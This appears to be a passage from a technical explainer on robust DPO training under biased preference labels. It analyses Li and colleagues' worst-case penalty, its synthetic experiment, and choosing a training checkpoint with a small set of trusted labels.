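Li and colleagues turn their worst-case penalty for wrong labels into a training objective. The expected loss on a pair is a straight line in the label probability, so an error of up to ρ in that probability raises the loss by at most ρ times the size of the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. With DPO's loss, that gap is βh, where h is the log-ratio log(π/π_base) of the first response minus that of the second. The penalty for the pair is therefore

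ρβ|h|.

Averaging over the policy's own pairs gives the full objective, the usual online loss plus ρβ times the average |h|. The penalty is zero when the policy is identical to the base policy, since h is then zero for every pair. The formula holds for any policy, although Li and colleagues prove convergence only for a simplified kind with a fixed, finite list of responses.

Suppose the oracle prefers the first response of a fixed pair with probability p above one half. With the penalty, the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p − ρ, or at h = 0 if p − ρ is below one half. Robust training therefore treats every preference as if it were weaker by ρ, and ignores preferences for which p is within ρ of one half.

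The theorem requires every oracle probability to be more than ρ away from both 0 and 1. In the example, the oracle prefers a flawed response to an ordinary one with probability 0.95, so ρ must stay below 0.05. The true probability is 0.27, so the oracle is off by 0.68, about 14 times as much as the theorem allows for. Even the largest permitted ρ reduces the fitted lead of flawed responses over ordinary ones only from 3 points to about 2.3. At β = 0.5, the ratio of flawed to ordinary responses would still grow about 90-fold, instead of 403-fold.

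A larger ρ wouldn't solve the problem even if the theorem permitted it, because a uniform ρ removes weak preferences first and the oracle's worst mistake is its strongest preference. Removing that mistake, a preference for flawed responses over ordinary ones, takes a ρ of at least 0.45. The oracle's correct preference for good responses over ordinary ones, which has a probability of 0.73, disappears once ρ reaches 0.23.

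The only experiment uses synthetic data, with 12 fixed candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven adjustable parameters. Wherever a stylistic feature conflicted with the true reward, Li and colleagues biased the oracle toward that feature by up to a known amount. The table gives the results for a maximum bias of 0.075, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Loss under the ideal oracle | Loss under the worst oracle | Average \|h\| |
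|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.493 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

Robust training had the lowest loss under the worst oracle, and a tuned KL penalty did nearly as well. But the robust policy resisted bad labels mostly by learning almost nothing from any labels. Its loss was close to log 2 (0.6931), which is the base policy's loss under every oracle, and its average |h| was tiny, so it had barely moved from the base policy. When Li and colleagues instead chose the largest ρ that kept the true reward within 0.001 of standard training, that ρ was only one-fortieth of the actual maximum bias. They acknowledge that developers won't know that bias outside a controlled test, and treat the choice of ρ as a question of how much risk to accept.

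### Choosing the stopping point with trusted labels

Each of these remedies has a setting that determines its strength, and the guarantees rarely help a developer choose it. A small set of trusted labels, from an answer key or from experts with enough time, can help directly with that choice.

The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and the trusted source compares its responses with the base policy's. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest win rate. Labelling a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then more around the best one, saves effort. The developer keeps the trusted labels out of training, because otherwise the policy will start to optimise for their errors too. The chosen checkpoint's measured win rate will also tend to be too high, because it is the highest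 of several noisy estimates, so the developer needs a fresh set of labels to report its quality.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a guarantee. With m checkpoints and n trusted comparisons for each, there is a 95% chance that the chosen checkpoint's win rate is within

2√(log(40m)/(2n))

of the best one's. For ten checkpoints and 1,000 comparisons each, this is 11 percentage points. With 100 comparisons each it is 35, although typical results will be closer than the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the trusted labels are right and that the held-out prompts resemble those the policy will meet in use.

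Developers only need to stop near the peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, stopping 20% too early or too late, measured in √KL, loses only 4% of the maximum gain, and an error of 50% loses a quarter of it. The main risk is going far past the peak, but a large decline is easy to detect. In the example with three kinds of response, about 11 trusted scores per checkpoint would usually reveal the fall in mean true reward from 0.095 at β = 2 to −0.60 at β = 0.5. Confirming the small gain from 0.08 to 0.095 would take about 9,000.

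The covariance identity makes it possible to label base responses once and reweight them to predict the outcome at each β. However, n labelled base responses carry only about as much information as n/C labelled responses from the trained policy. At β = 0.5 in the example, C is 52, so 1,000 labelled base responses are about as informative as 19 from the trained policy. Once the policy has moved far from the base, labels on the checkpoints' own responses are more useful.

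A trusted source that shares the oracle's blind spots will approve the wrong checkpoint, as the gold oracle in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have done. Small samples also miss rare failures. If a checkpoint gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 responses with trusted labels includes no dangerous answer.
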